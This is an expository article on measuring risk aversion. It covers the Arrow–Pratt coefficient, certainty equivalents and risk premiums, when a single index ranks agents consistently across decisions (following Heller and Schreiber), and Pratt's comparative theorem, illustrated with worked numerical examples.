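# When a single index of risk aversion ranks people the same way across different decisions

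## Utility, certainty equivalents and the Arrow–Pratt coefficient

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a sure sum of money to a gamble that pays the same sum on average. Economists often compare people's risk aversion using an index, a rule that gives each decision-maker one number. The best-known index is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt, who arrived at it separately in the 1960s.

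If Ann scores higher than Ben on an index of risk aversion, the everyday sense of "more risk-averse" suggests that she will pay more than he would to insure the same house, put less money into the same shares, and turn down more of the same gambles. Economists call an index consistent with a decision if a higher score always goes with more caution in that decision. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient is consistent with some decisions over some gambles and inconsistent with others because of what it measures.

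### Expected utility

The theory behind the coefficient began with the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713. A player tosses a coin until the first heads. The prize is 1 unit of money if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, yet nobody seems willing to pay more than a modest price to play. In 1738 Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra unit of money adds value for a person, but less than the one before. A player with 10 units of wealth who values wealth by its logarithm would then pay at most 2.88 units for the game, as Gollier, Hammitt and Treich note in *Risk and Choice* (2013).

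John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea its modern form in the 1940s by deriving it from axioms about preference. An agent (a decision-maker) has current wealth w and a utility function u, which assigns a number to every level of wealth. A gamble g is a random change in wealth with a positive average and some chance of a loss. The agent judges the gamble by its expected utility E[u(w + g)], the probability-weighted average of the utilities of her possible final wealth levels. She accepts if this is at least u(w), her utility if she declines.

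Her aversion to risk depends on the shape of u. When u is concave, each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. With logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, winning 10 adds 0.095 to utility and losing 10 subtracts 0.105, so a fair coin toss for 10 lowers her expected utility even though the expected gain is zero. More generally, Jensen's inequality states that if u is concave, E[u(X)] is never more than u(E[X]) for any random wealth X. The converse also holds, so, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* states, an agent is risk-averse if and only if her utility function is concave.

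Many economists interpret the curvature of the utility function u as the falling satisfaction that each extra unit of money brings. Alaoui and Penta (2025) dispute this in *What's in a u?*, arguing that an agent's risk attitude depends on both her marginal utility of money and, independently, her attitude to "pure risk". The definition of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is the same under either view, because u enters it only as a summary of how the agent ranks gambles.

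### Certainty equivalents and risk premiums

An agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100 is offered two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. Gamble 1 is a gain of 12 or a loss of 10, averaging a gain of 1. Gamble 2 is a gain of 200 or a loss of 20, averaging a gain of 90. How much is each gamble worth to the agent?

The certainty equivalent answers this in money. It is the sure change in wealth c that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble:

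u(w + c) = E[u(w + g)]

(Some texts, including the MIT notes, use the name for the total w + c.) With logarithmic utility, the average utility of two wealth levels is the logarithm of their geometric mean, so 100 + c equals that mean. For Gamble 1, 100 + c is the square root of 112 × 90, or about 100.40, so the certainty equivalent is about 0.40. For Gamble 2, 100 + c is the square root of 300 × 80, or about 154.9, so the certainty equivalent is about 54.9. Both are positive, so this agent accepts both gambles although she is risk-averse.

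Her aversion appears as a risk premium, the gamble's average minus its certainty equivalent, which is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 for Gamble 1 and 90 − 54.9 = 35.1 for Gamble 2. If she already held Gamble 2, she would give up as much as 35.1 of its average value to remove the uncertainty, which is why Pratt also called the премium an insurance premium. Heller and Schreiber (2020), in *Short-Term Investments and Indices of Risk*, instead write the premium as a negative amount, so a higher number means a more attractive gamble. In finance, "risk premium" commonly refers to a different quantity, a security's return minus the risk-free interest rate.

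Premiums allow a direct comparison of Ann and Ben, but only for the gamble being considered. A different gamble gives different premiums and possibly a different ranking. An index therefore has to depend only on the agent's own u and w.

### From curvature to the coefficient

Concavity makes an agent risk-averse, but the second derivative u'', which measures how sharply the curve bends, cannot serve as an index of risk aversion because it depends on the unit of utility. Expected-utility theory fixes a utility function only up to a change of origin and unit. Replacing u by v = a + bu, with b positive, preserves every comparison of gambles and every certainty equivalent, but it multiplies the second derivative by b. At a wealth of 100, ln(x) has a second derivative of −0.0001 and 1000 ln(x) has one of −0.1, although agents with these two functions would always make identical choices.

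Dividing by the first derivative removes the problem, because v' is also b times u' and the factor b cancels. This gives the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, or coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

ρ(u, w) = −u''(w) / u'(w)

The minus sign makes the coefficient positive for a risk-averse agent. For both ln(x) and 1000 ln(x), the coefficient is 1/w, or 0.01 at a wealth of 100. Arrow wrote the same quantity as the derivative of −log u', which is the proportional rate at which marginal utility falls as wealth rises. For an agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, one more unit of wealth lowers the value of the next unit by about one per cent.

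The coefficient is measured per unit of money, as Perversi and Regazzini point out in *Inequality and risk aversion in economies open to altruistic attitudes* (2015). A coefficient of 0.01 per dollar becomes 0.0001 when money is measured in cents, so two people's coefficients can be compared only if they use the same unit. Relative risk aversion, −w u''(w)/u'(w), is the coefficient times wealth and has no unit. For logarithmic utility it is 1 at every level of wealth. Absolute risk aversion suits gambles in fixed amounts of money, and relative risk aversion suits gambles in percentages of current wealth, a distinction that Yaari draws in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*.

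According to Yaari, Arrow presented the coefficient in a 1963 lecture in Helsinki, published in 1965, while Pratt was working independently along the same lines. Pratt's paper, *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted in 2013), gives a measure for small risks and a comparison of agents that covers risks of every size. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already published the index −u''/(2u'), half the modern coefficient, in a 1952 article available in English since 2012 as *On preferability*. In 2006 Mark Rubinstein credited him with anticipating Arrow and Pratt by over a decade, including the special case of constant absolute risk aversion. *De Finetti on Risk Aversion* (2009) examined how far this was true and corrected some minor errors in de Finetti's work.

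### How the coefficient varies with wealth

The coefficient depends on wealth as well as on the utility function, so one person can have quite different coefficients when poor and when rich. Two families of utility functions keep this variation simple.

The first has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Its members have the form u(x) = −exp(−ρx), so −u''/u' equals ρ at every x. Wealth does not affect a CARA agent's decisions about gambles, because exp(−ρ(w + g)) equals exp(−ρw) times exp(−ρg), and the first factor is the same for every option. A CARA agent with ρ = 0.01 has a risk premium of 0.60 for Gamble 1 whether she owns 100 or a million.

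Utility with constant relative risk aversion has the form u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln(x) when γ = 1. Relative risk aversion is γ at every level of wealth, while absolute risk aversion is γ/x, which falls as wealth rises. For the agent with logarithmic utility, the premium for Gamble 1 falls from 0.60 at a wealth of 100 to 0.06 at 1,000.

Most economists find a pattern of this kind, called decreasing absolute risk aversion, more plausible than CARA. One can define it by behaviour, without derivatives. Pratt required the risk premium for every gamble to fall as wealth rises. Philip Dybvig and Steven Lippman, following Yaari, required an agent who accepts a gamble at one wealth level to accept it at all higher ones. Both definitions are equivalent to a coefficient that declines with wealth. Nielsen (1997) showed in *Monotone Risk Aversion* that this equivalence holds, in a slightly generalised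 form, even when u lacks a second derivative at some points.

Arrow hypothesized that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth while relative risk aversion rises. The first part of this hypothesis rules out the quadratic utility function u(x) = x − bx², which was popular for its convenience. Its coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 2b/(1 − 2bx), which increases with x, so a quadratic agent would pay more to avoid the same gamble after becoming richer. In Yaari's account, this was a serious loss because mean-variance analysis, which judges an investment by its average and variance alone, was discarded along with quadratic utility.

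### The small-risk approximation

The coefficient is defined by the shape of the utility curve, and Pratt's approximation connects it to behaviour. For a small gamble, the risk premium is about half the coefficient times the gamble's variance.

Write μ for the gamble's average, σ² for its variance and π for the risk premium. By definition,

E[u(w + g)] = u(w + μ − π)

Expand both sides around the average final wealth, w + μ. On the left, keep terms up to the second order. The first-order term contains g − μ, whose average is zero, so it vanishes, and the left side becomes approximately

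u(w + μ) + ½ u''(w + μ) σ²

On the right, a first-order expansion is enough. The premium is itself about as small as the variance, so its square is negligible. This gives

u(w + μ) − u'(w + μ) π

Setting the two equal and solving for π yields ½σ² times −u''/u' at w + μ. If μ is also small, the coefficient there hardly differs from the coefficient at current wealth, and

π ≈ ½ ρ(u, w) σ²

In this formula, only ρ depends on the agent and only σ² depends on the gamble. So if Ann's coefficient is higher than Ben's, her premium is also higher for any small enough gamble.

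The formula is exact for gambles of any size if the agent has CARA utility and the gamble is normally distributed. The expected value of exp(−ρg) is then exp(−ρμ + ½ρ²σ²), so the certainty equivalent is μ − ½ρσ² and the premium is ½ρσ². Only the mean and variance matter to the agent, which justifies mean-variance analysis in this narrow case.

Because the premium depends on the variance, it shrinks much faster than the gamble does. A tenth of Gamble 2 is an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 2. The average falls from 90 to 9, but the logarithmic agent's premium falls from 35.1 to 0.56, less than a sixtieth of its original size. An agent with smooth utility is almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are tiny, and two results in the MIT notes follow from this. However risk-averse she is, she will put at least a little money into any asset with a positive expected return, and she will buy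 less than full insurance whenever the price exceeds the expected loss. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) treats the growth of premiums with the size of the risk as a separate concept, "size-of-risk aversion". Agents who have it pay a larger percentage over the fair price to insure against larger risks.

The approximation requires a small gamble. For the logarithmic agent with a wealth of 100, the coefficient is 0.01, and the approximation's accuracy differs greatly between the two examples.

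| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 90 |
| Variance | 121 | 12,100 |
| Certainty equivalent | 0.40 | 54.9 |
| Risk premium | 0.60 | 35.1 |
| Approximate premium, ½ρσ² | 0.605 | 60.5 |

The formula's error is under one per cent for Gamble 1, but it overstates the premium for Gamble 2 by more than 70 per cent, so anyone who relied on it would value that gamble at 29.5 instead of 54.9.

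Most of that error comes from the last step of the derivation, which evaluated the coefficient at current wealth instead of average final wealth. With Gamble 2, the agent's average final wealth is 190. Her coefficient there is only about 0.0053, and using that value in the formula gives a premium of 31.8. The remaining gap between 31.8 and 35.1 comes from the higher-order terms of the expansion. As Heller and Schreiber summarize it, Pratt's condition for neglecting these terms is that the third absolute central moment (the average cubed distance from the mean) be small relative to the variance. For a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, this ratio is half the distance between the outcomes, so it is 11 for Gamble 1 and 110 for Gamble 2, compared with current wealth of 100.

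The same gamble can be large for one agent and small for another. At a wealth of 1,000, the logarithmic agent's premium for Gamble 2 is 5.6 and the approximation gives 6.05, an error of about nine per cent. At a wealth of 100, the gamble takes her down to 80, where her coefficient is 0.0125, or up to 300, where it is 0.0033. Her coefficient at 100 doesn't determine how her utility curves over the rest of that range. A ranking of agents that holds for gambles of every size therefore requires comparing their coefficients at every wealth level, as Pratt proved.

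## What it means for an index to be consistent with a decision function

Pratt's approximation connects the Arrow–Pratt coefficient to one decision, how much an agent would pay to avoid a small risk. People also accept and refuse gambles, choose how much to invest, and judge what an investment opportunity is worth to them. To determine whether a single number ranks people correctly in all of these decisions, we need to specify which people and gambles we are comparing and how to measure caution in each decision. Heller and Schreiber give exact definitions, which they use to prove a theorem about short-term investments but which apply to gambles of any kind.

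### Agents, gambles and decision functions

An agent in the framework is a pair (u, w) of a utility function u and a wealth w, so Ann with a wealth of 100 and Ann with a wealth of 1,000 are two agents, and an index may give them different numbers. The utility function has a positive first derivative and a negative second derivative everywhere, so every agent is risk-averse.

One can think of a gamble g as the net return, y − x, on an investment in which the agent pays x and receives a random sum y. Requiring a positive average and some chance of a loss excludes cases in which everyone would invest alike. If the average were zero or negative, no risk-averse agent would invest, and if a loss were impossible, every agent would want to invest as much as she could.

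A decision function assigns a number to each pair of agent and gamble, which is higher when the agent finds the gamble more attractive for the decision in question. Heller and Schreiber study four of them. The acceptance function is for choosing whether to take the whole gamble or reject it. It equals 1 if the agent accepts, meaning E[u(w + g)] ≥ u(w), and 0 otherwise.

The optimal allocation applies when the agent can scale the gamble up or down:

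α* = the α ≥ 0 that maximizes E[u(w + αg)]

An α* of 0.4 means she would take 40 per cent of the gamble. An α* above 1 means she would take more than the whole gamble, for instance by investing borrowed money.

The optimal certainty equivalent V is the sure gain that is worth as much to her as the chance to invest at that best scale:

u(w + V) = E[u(w + α*g)]

V is never lower than the ordinary certainty equivalent, which fixes the scale at 1, and it is never negative, because the agent can choose a scale of zero. Heller and Schreiber take this function from Hellman and Schreiber (2018), *Indexing gamble desirability by extending proportional stochastic dominance*, which characterizes two ways of ordering gambles when agents choose the best proportion of each.

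The last function uses the risk premium π. A high premium means the agent dislikes the gamble's risk, so the decision function is −π.

Some agents would scale a gamble up without limit. Suppose an agent's marginal utility falls as she gets richer but stays between 1 and 2. Each extra unit of Gamble 2, the even chance of gaining 200 or losing 20, then adds at least ½ × 200 × 1 to her expected utility and subtracts at most ½ × 20 × 2. Her expected utility therefore rises by at least 80 with each extra unit, so no scale is best. Heller and Schreiber set both α* and V to infinity in such cases.

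For the agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, the four functions have these values. (Gamble 1 is the even chance of gaining 12 or losing 10.)

| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal allocation α* | 0.83 | 2.25 |
| Optimal certainty equivalent V | 0.42 | 73.9 |
| Minus the risk premium, −π | −0.60 | −35.1 |

She accepts both gambles, but if she could choose the scale, she would take five-sixths of Gamble 1 and 2.25 times Gamble 2, which would mean risking 45 to win 450 on Gamble 2. Being able to choose the scale raises the value of Gamble 2 to her from 54.9 to 73.9 and hardly changes the value of Gamble 1. Gamble 2 is more attractive than Gamble 1 by allocation and by optimal certainty equivalent, but less attractive by risk premium. So even for one agent, the ranking of gambles from safe to risky depends on the decision.

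### The definition

A risk-aversion index φ gives each agent one positive number, whatever the gamble. It is consistent with a decision function f over a given domain, meaning a set of agents and a set of gambles, if for every two agents and every gamble in the domain

φ(u, w) > φ(u′, w′) if and only if f((u, w), g) < f((u′, w′), g)

From left to right, this means that an agent with a higher index is strictly more cautious about every gamble. From right to left, if Ann is more cautious than Ben about even one gamble, her index must be higher than his. It follows that two agents must make the same decision about every gamble if their indices are equal, and about none if their indices differ.

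The 2019 working version of Heller and Schreiber uses "at least" and "at most" instead of the strict inequalities. The two definitions are equivalent, because negating both sides and swapping the agents turns one into the other.

Consistency depends on both the index and the domain of agents and gambles. Removing agents or gambles from the domain never destroys consistency, but adding a single gamble can. The claim that the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is consistent with the risk premium is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which agents and gambles it covers.

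Some domains have no consistent index. Heller and Schreiber show that a consistent index exists if and only if every gamble in the domain ranks the agents in the same order. The condition is necessary because each gamble's ranking must be the reverse of the ranking by φ, and φ doesn't depend on the gamble. It is sufficient because we can fix any gamble g₀ in the domain and define each agent's index as exp(−f((u, w), g₀)), or as any other positive, strictly decreasing function of f((u, w), g₀). This index orders the agents correctly for g₀, and therefore for every other gamble, since they all give the same order. On such a domain, one could learn the whole ranking by observing what each agent does with one gamble.

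The condition fails easily, for example between the logarithmic agent, whose coefficient is 0.01 at her wealth of 100, and a CARA agent whose coefficient is 0.008 at every wealth.

| Risk premium | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic agent | 0.60 | 35.1 |
| CARA agent | 0.48 | 43.2 |

The logarithmic agent is more cautious about Gamble 1, and the CARA agent is more cautious about Gamble 2. No index can therefore be consistent with the risk premium over a domain that contains both agents and both gambles. Any index, whether Arrow and Pratt's or another, must rank one agent above the other or rank them equal, and each of these rankings is wrong for at least one of the gambles.

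A consistent index, where one exists, is unique only up to strictly increasing transformations, because consistency concerns only order. If the coefficient ρ is consistent, so are ρ², the square root of ρ, and ρ/2, the version de Finetti published in 1952. If Ann's index is 0.02 and Ben's is 0.01, Ann is more cautious, but the ratio of 2 has no meaning in itself, because squaring the index would change it to 4. Finding how much more Ann would pay, or how much less she would invest, requires a formula for the decision itself.

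The same reasoning extends to several decisions at once. One index can serve two decision functions f and k only if, for all agents in the domain and all gambles g and h,

f((u, w), g) < f((u′, w′), g) if and only if k((u, w), h) < k((u′, w′), h)

If Ann has a higher premium than Ben for one gamble, she must also invest less than he does in every gamble in the domain. This is stricter than having a separate consistent index for each decision, since those indices might rank the agents differently.

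### CARA agents and normal gambles

All of these demands are easiest to meet on a domain where two numbers fully describe a gamble and one number captures everything relevant about an agent. In one such domain, agents have CARA utility with any positive ρ and any wealth, and gambles are normally distributed with a positive mean μ and a positive standard deviation σ. Heller and Schreiber collect the known results for this case in their Claim 1, and all of them follow from one calculation.

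If the agent takes α units of the gamble, her gain is normal with mean αμ and variance α²σ². A CARA agent's certainty equivalent for a normal gain is its mean minus half of ρ times its variance, so the certainty equivalent of α units is

C(α) = αμ − ½ρα²σ²

The average gain grows in proportion to α and the premium in proportion to α², so as α increases, C rises from zero, peaks and then falls. Each decision function corresponds to a feature of this curve.

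At a scale of 1, the risk premium π is the familiar ½ρσ². The agent accepts the whole gamble if C(1), which is μ − ½ρσ², is at least zero. That is the case when

ρ ≤ 2μ/σ²

The optimal allocation is at the peak of the curve, where the derivative μ − ρασ² is zero. This gives

α* = μ/(ρσ²)

Substituting α* into C gives the height of the peak, the optimal certainty equivalent:

V = μ²/(ρσ²) − ½μ²/(ρσ²) = μ²/(2ρσ²)

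At the best scale, α*, the premium is exactly half of the average gain. The curve is a parabola that starts at zero, peaks at α* and returns to zero at 2α*, so the agent accepts a whole unit of the gamble exactly when her α* is at least one half. For example, someone who would choose to hold 40 per cent of a gamble refuses it if she must take all of it or none.

For any normal gamble, π rises with ρ while α* and V fall, so an agent with a higher ρ is strictly more cautious by all three measures. The index ρ is therefore fully consistent with all three decisions, which rank agents in the same order. A higher ρ is also less likely to fall below the acceptance rule's threshold of 2μ/σ², but this is a weaker case of consistency because the rule gives only yes-or-no answers.

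Suppose Ann and Ben are both CARA agents, with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01, and each considers three normal gambles. The small gamble has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, the medium one a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 40, and the large one a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 60. In each cell, Ann's value comes before Ben's.

| Ann / Ben | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
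| Risk premium | 1 / 0.5 | 16 / 8 | 36 / 18 |
| Accepts the whole gamble | yes / yes | no / yes | yes / yes |
| Optimal allocation | 1 / 2 | 0.31 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 1.11 |
| Optimal certainty equivalent | 1 / 2 | 1.56 / 3.13 | 11.1 / 22.2 |
| Ordinary certainty equivalent | 1 / 1.5 | −6 / 2 | 4 / 22 |

The threshold for the medium gamble is 2 × 10/1,600 = 0.0125, which lies between the two coefficients, so Ben accepts it and Ann refuses. Ann would still take 31 per cent of it, and being able to do so is worth 1.56 to her. In every column her premium is twice Ben's, and her allocation and optimal certainty equivalent are half of his. The ratio of the coefficients is meaningful here because of the formulas.

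Wealth does not affect any of these figures, but it matters when the decision is what share of one's wealth to invest. Heller and Schreiber cover this case in an appendix, where gambles are percentage returns and the coefficient of relative risk aversion, ρ times wealth, replaces ρ in all the results. Suppose Ann has a wealth of 100 and Ben has 1,000, and both consider an asset whose return averages 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best amount to invest is 0.05/(ρ × 0.04), which is 62.5 for Ann and 125 for Ben, or 62.5 per cent of Ann's wealth and 12.5 per cent of Ben's.

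Ann invests less money than Ben but a larger share of her wealth. Absolute risk aversion is consistent with the amounts they invest, and relative risk aversion is consistent with the shares. No index is consistent with both, because the amounts and the shares rank Ann and Ben in opposite orders. Whether Ann is more risk-averse than Ben therefore depends on which measure we choose.

The index can also change if the agent follows a rule other than maximizing expected utility. Heller and Schreiber mention Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart's analysis of an agent who accepts or rejects gambles to avoid bankruptcy. That agent's choices depend only on wealth, and a richer agent can accept more gambles without risking bankruptcy, so the index must fall as wealth rises.

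### Ranking people and ranking gambles

A mirror image of the definition ranks gambles instead of people. A risk index Q gives each gamble one number, whoever the agent, and it is consistent with f over a domain if for every agent and every two gambles

Q(g) > Q(h) if and only if f((u, w), g) < f((u, w), h)

A consistent index of riskiness exists if and only if all agents in the domain rank the gambles in the same order. Aumann and Serrano (2006), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, explain why one might want an index of riskiness as well as one of risk aversion. Whether someone takes a gamble depends on how risky it is and how averse to risk she is, but Arrow and Pratt measured only the aversion. Aumann and Serrano compare this to discussing who feels the cold most without a concept of temperature.

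On the domain of CARA agents and normal gambles, the coefficient ρ is the right index of people for each of the decisions, but ranking the gambles requires three different indices. The premium ½ρσ² orders them by standard deviation. The allocation μ/(ρσ²) orders them by variance divided by mean, and acceptance gives the same order, apart from ties. The optimal certainty equivalent μ²/(2ρσ²) orders them by standard deviation divided by mean, which is the inverse of the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance that divides average return by standard deviation. Each index puts the three gambles that Ann and Ben considered in a different order.

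| | Small | Medium | Large | From least to most risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 40 | 60 | small, medium, large |
| Variance over mean | 50 | 160 | 90 | small, large, medium |
| Standard deviation over mean | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | large, medium, small |

Ann's and Ben's premiums, allocations and optimal certainty equivalents show that they agree on each of these orders, even though they disagree about how much caution a gamble calls for. Heller and Schreiber conclude that risk has several dimensions and that each decision depends on a different one.

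Aumann and Serrano reject the standard deviation and the inverse Sharpe ratio as measures of riskiness. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble makes it better for everyone but leaves its standard deviation unchanged, which they consider a serious defect. A CARA agent's risk premium also stays the same, because the sum raises the gamble's average and its certainty equivalent equally, and the premium is the difference between them. The standard deviation is the right index for the premium because the premium does not depend on how good the gamble is on average.

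The ratio of standard deviation to mean is the same for an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1 as for an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. They also find this odd, but an agent who can choose how many units of a gamble to take would take a millionth as many of the larger one and end up in the same position.

Another of Heller and Schreiber's examples shows that the index can fail for gambles that aren't normal. One gamble loses 1 with probability 0.02 and gains 1 otherwise. An improved version also loses 1 with probability 0.02, but gains 1 or 2 with probability 0.49 each. The improved gamble never pays less, and any agent would value the chance to invest in it at least as highly. Yet the index rates it as riskier, because its ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.42, compared with 0.29 for the original. This doesn't contradict Claim 1, which covers only normal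 gambles. One normal gamble is better than another in this sense only if it has the same standard deviation and a higher mean. Its ratio is then lower, so the index correctly rates it as less risky.

### When a decision function splits into two parts

Heller and Schreiber trace the existence of both kinds of index to a property that they call separability. A decision function is separable if it is the product of a part that depends only on the agent and a part that depends only on the gamble:

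f((u, w), g) = a(u, w) × b(g)

With CARA agents and normal gambles, the allocation is 1/ρ times μ/σ², the optimal certainty equivalent is 1/(2ρ) times (μ/σ)², and minus the premium is −ρ/2 times σ². Each is the product of a part that depends on the agent, a(u, w), and a part that depends on the gamble, b(g). b(g) cancels when comparing two agents facing the same gamble, and a(u, w) cancels when comparing two gambles for the same agent. So all gambles rank the agents alike and all agents rank the gambles alike, provided that neither part is ever zero or changes sign. If b(g) were positive for some gambles and negative for others, the ranking of agents would reverse between them. In these three formulas, each part keeps the same sign.

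The ordinary certainty equivalent, μ − ½ρσ², is not separable. If it were, the ratio of Ann's value to Ben's would be the same for every gamble, but it is 1 to 1.5 for the small gamble and −6 to 2 for the medium one. Ann therefore prefers the small gamble, while Ben prefers the medium one. A CARA agent prefers the medium gamble if her coefficient is below about 0.0107, the value at which that gamble's extra average gain of 8 equals its extra premium. Agents on opposite sides of this value rank the two gambles differently, so no risk index can be consistent with the ordinary certainty equivalent.

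The coefficient still ranks the agents. For any given normal gamble, μ − ½ρσ² falls as ρ rises, so Ann's value is below Ben's for the small, medium and large gambles alike. The 2019 version of Heller and Schreiber includes the ordinary certainty equivalent among the functions for which ρ is a consistent index. Separability, given parts of constant sign, is therefore sufficient for a consistent risk-aversion index but not necessary. The necessary condition is only that the agent enters the decision function through a single number and that, for every gamble, the function falls as that number rises. The gamble can enter in a more complicated way.

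The premium is the gamble's average minus the ordinary certainty equivalent. When two agents face the same gamble, its average is the same for both, so the agent with the higher premium always has the lower certainty equivalent. This holds for any utility functions and any gambles for which both quantities are finite. An index of people that is consistent with one quantity is therefore consistent with the other. The two quantities behave differently when one agent compares two gambles, because the gambles' averages usually differ and an agent may accept a larger premium for a higher average. How large a premium she will accept depends on her coefficient, which is why agents rank the gambles differently.

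### Ties in yes-or-no decisions

The acceptance function has only two values, so people with different coefficients can have the same value. Ann and Ben both accept the small gamble, which gives each of them a value of 1. But consistency requires Ann's value to be strictly lower than Ben's, because her coefficient is higher. Contrary to Claim 1, the coefficient is therefore not consistent with acceptance on this domain.

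No other index would be consistent either. Ann and Ben make different decisions on the medium gamble, so the index would have to give them different numbers, but they make the same decision on the small gamble, which would require equal numbers. The ranking of gambles by variance over mean, which Claim 1 also describes as consistent with acceptance, has the same problem. Ann accepts both the small gamble and the large one, although their ratios are 50 and 90.

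Later in the paper, Heller and Schreiber acknowledge that a function with two values cannot have a consistent risk index, because an agent may well reject both of two gambles although one is riskier. For acceptance they turn to a milder condition, weak consistency. They state it for investments over a short enough time, but it makes sense on any domain:

if φ(u, w) > φ(u′, w′), then f((u, w), g) ≤ f((u′, w′), g)

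An index is weakly consistent with a decision function if a higher index never goes with a bolder decision, though different index values may go with the same decision. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion meets this condition for CARA agents and normal gambles. If Ann accepts a gamble, her coefficient is at most 2μ/σ², and Ben's is lower, so he accepts it too. In Claim 1, acceptance is weakly consistent with both the coefficient and the variance-to-mean index.

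Acceptance is also not separable, although Heller and Schreiber describe all of their decision functions as products of two parts. Ann and Ben both have the value 1 for the small gamble, and Ben has the value 1 for the medium one. If the function were a product, the parts for Ann and for the medium gamble would both be nonzero, so Ann's value for the medium gamble would be nonzero too. But she rejects that gamble, so her value is 0. The agent accepts when (2/ρ) × (μ/σ²) is at least 1. This quantity is a product of two parts, but acceptance depends only on whether it reaches 1.

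Weak consistency is easy to satisfy. As Heller and Schreiber note, a constant index is weakly consistent with any decision function, since it never ranks one agent above another. Sorting agents into bands of low, medium and high ρ also preserves weak consistency, although it removes all differences within a band. A weakly consistent index is informative only if it distinguishes between agents who behave differently.

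Observing enough gambles on this domain distinguishes any two agents with different coefficients, because some normal gamble has a threshold between their coefficients. For example, a gamble with a mean of 0.9975 and a standard deviation of 10 has a threshold of 0.01995, so an agent with a coefficient of 0.0199 accepts it and one with a coefficient of 0.02 refuses. A single answer often leaves two agents tied, but the full set of gambles that an agent accepts determines her coefficient exactly. These sets are nested, so Ben, who has the lower coefficient, accepts every gamble that Ann accepts and some that she refuses.

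One can compare gambles in the same way, by which agents reject them. *Comparing Local Risks by Acceptance and Rejection* (Schreiber, 2012) uses an ordering due to Hart, in which one gamble "acceptance dominates" another if every agent who rejects it also rejects the other. If the gambles are normal and the agents are CARA, this ordering ranks every pair, and the gamble with the lower ratio of variance to mean dominates. If the ordering covers gambles in general and all risk-averse agents, neither gamble dominates the other in many pairs.

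## Pratt's theorem and why one number is usually too little

CARA agents are easy to compare because their coefficients do not depend on wealth. When coefficients vary with wealth, Pratt's theorem gives the exact condition for one agent to be at least as cautious as another about every gamble.

### The coefficient curve

It helps to measure everything from the agent's current wealth. Write U(x) = u(w + x) for her utility after a change of x in her wealth. Her coefficient after that change is

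r(x) = −U''(x) / U'(x)

At x = 0, r(x) is the ordinary Arrow–Pratt coefficient. For the agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, r(x) is 1/(100 + x), which falls from 0.0125 after a loss of 20 to 0.01 at current wealth and 0.0033 after a gain of 200. For a CARA agent, r(x) is constant.

The coefficient is the proportional rate at which marginal utility falls, so the area under the curve gives the total fall:

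U'(x) = U'(0) × exp(−∫ r(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to x

Integrating once more recovers U, apart from its origin and unit. The curve therefore determines every choice the agent makes between gambles, which *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024) lists among Pratt's results. A single coefficient is just one point on the curve.

### The theorem

Let Ann and Ben now be any two risk-averse agents, with utilities U_A and U_B and coefficient curves r_A and r_B. The following four statements are equivalent.

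1. At every x, r_A(x) is at least as high as r_B(x).
2. Ann's utility is a concave transformation of Ben's: U_A(x) = T(U_B(x)) for some increasing, concave function T.
3. Ann's certainty equivalent is no higher than Ben's for every gamble.
4. Ann invests no more than Ben in every risky asset, and this remains true if both of them first gain or lose the same sure sum.

When these statements hold, Ann is more risk-averse than Ben in Pratt's sense. Crawford (1991) sets out the theorem in this four-part form in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*. Pratt's own list compared risk premiums, which is the same as comparing certainty equivalents, and did not include investment. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya had already proved the link between certainty equivalents and concave transformations in 1934, as a result about averages, but did not apply it to choice under risk, as Curello,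 Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) note in *Outside options and risk attitude*.

Pratt's list also had a condition on ratios of utility differences, which Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, state for three outcomes. Suppose an agent can keep her current wealth or take a bet that wins 12 or loses 10. She is indifferent when the odds of winning equal the ratio of the utility she would lose to the utility she would gain. With logarithmic utility, she needs a 48.2 per cent chance of winning if her wealth is 100, but only 45.7 per cent if it is 1,000. Ann is more risk-averse than Ben in Pratt's sense exactly when, for every choice between a sure middle outcome and a bet on a better and a worse one, she requires odds of winning at least as high as he does.

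### Why the four statements are equivalent

The chain rule connects the coefficient curves to the concave transformation. Both utilities rise with x, so each level of Ben's utility corresponds to exactly one level of Ann's. An increasing T with U_A(x) = T(U_B(x)) therefore always exists, and only its concavity is in question. Differentiating gives

U_A'(x) = T'(U_B(x)) × U_B'(x)

Taking logarithms, differentiating again and changing the sign gives

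r_A(x) = r_B(x) − U_B'(x) × T''(U_B(x)) / T'(U_B(x))

Because U_B' and T' are both positive, r_A is at least as high as r_B exactly where T'' is zero or negative. For example, if Ann and Ben are CARA agents with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01, U_A is −exp(−0.02x) and U_B is −exp(−0.01x). Then T(t) = −t², which is increasing and concave for the negative values that U_B takes.

The chain rule also shows that T' is the ratio of Ann's marginal utility to Ben's. Concavity of T means this ratio never rises as the two get richer. Nielsen uses the ratio to compare utility functions that lack a second derivative, since it requires only the first.

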